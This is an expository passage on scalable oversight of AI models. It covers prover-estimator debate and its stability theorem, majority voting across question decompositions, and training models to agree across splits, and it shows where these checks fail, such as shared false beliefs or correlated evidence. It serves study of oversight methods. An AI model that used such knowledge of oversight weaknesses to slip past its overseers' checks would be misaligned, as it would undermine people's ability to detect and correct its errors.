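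Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with $d$ levels, an honest prover that knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a stable split earns an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, whether or not its split is stable, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions it answers correctly. An unstable split therefore doesn't help a false answer win, but a true answer loses if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable.

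The prover needs to find only one stable split, and training should reward it for doing so. This partly solves the problem of recognising good splits, because nobody has to compare them by inspection. But it selects for robust arguments, which may still be incomplete. A stable argument for closing a maternity ward may draw on many independent studies of cost and omit the consideration that matters most to patients.

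The theorem also has practical limits. The estimator's size grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof that a suitable estimator exists uses a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so no one can run it on questions without an answer key. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to experiments to test whether training ordinary language models produces such an estimator.

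According to a July 2026 revision, an earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the probability that each sub-answer, considered on its own, is wrong. Three researchers who joined as authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Averaging over splits and training for agreement

One remedy for decomposition dependence is to split each question in several ways and train the model on the most common answer. If three splits each independently lead to a wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong at most 10.4% of the time. The model would also depend less on one overseer's habits.

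The gain is smaller when the splits share a mistake. If the model has learned that the war ended in 1944, for example, every split that uses the date will lead to Eleanor Roosevelt. Suppose that on 10% of questions the model has a false belief that affects every split, and that the rest of the 20% error rate is independent. A vote among three splits is then wrong up to 13.1% of the time. With many more splits the rate approaches 10% but never falls below it, because voting can't correct a belief that affects every split.

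Stable arguments have a similar weakness when they rely on many pieces of evidence. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, examines a method from the 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper for making a split stable by taking a majority vote over independent evidence for each subclaim. The protocol cannot verify that the evidence is independent, and ten studies that use the same faulty dataset can all be wrong together. The post's author says that no specialist has checked the argument, but the paper itself lists the concern as an open problem.

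One could go further and reward the model directly for giving the same answer under every split. This removes inconsistency without necessarily improving accuracy. When asked directly, GPT-5.1 answered 152 of 282 MuSiQue questions (54%) correctly, and its decomposed answer differed from its direct answer on 99. If training made every decomposed answer match the direct one, agreement would rise to 100% but accuracy would remain at 54%. Withholding the answer when the two differed had raised accuracy on the remaining questions to 70%, but after such training the two would never differ, so no answers would be withheld.

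Training on the majority answer can do more damage on individual questions. Suppose two splits lead to Eleanor Roosevelt because both reduce the date to a year, and a third leads to Bess Truman because it keeps the month. Eleanor Roosevelt wins the vote, and the model learns to give that answer under all three splits. Training has removed both the right answer and the disagreement that might have led someone to look for it. In later rounds, the model may use the wrong answer as a sub-answer to other questions, which can cause otherwise sound splits to produce wrong answers too.

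Ordinary amplification carries a milder version of this risk, because it trains the model's direct answers to match the answers it reaches when the overseer splits the question. An overseer could reserve some ways of splitting questions for checking and never train on them. These would be a better test than the splits the model has been trained to satisfy, but they would still miss a false belief that affects the answers under every split.

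The 2018 experiments handled some disagreements differently. When the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, the overseer program returned a question mark instead of choosing among them. For shortest paths, it also compared two candidates for the next point on the route. It checked whether each was connected to the starting point and, if both were, asked which was closer to the destination. The connection check could catch a mistake both candidates shared, because the program looked up the connections in the graph instead of asking the model.
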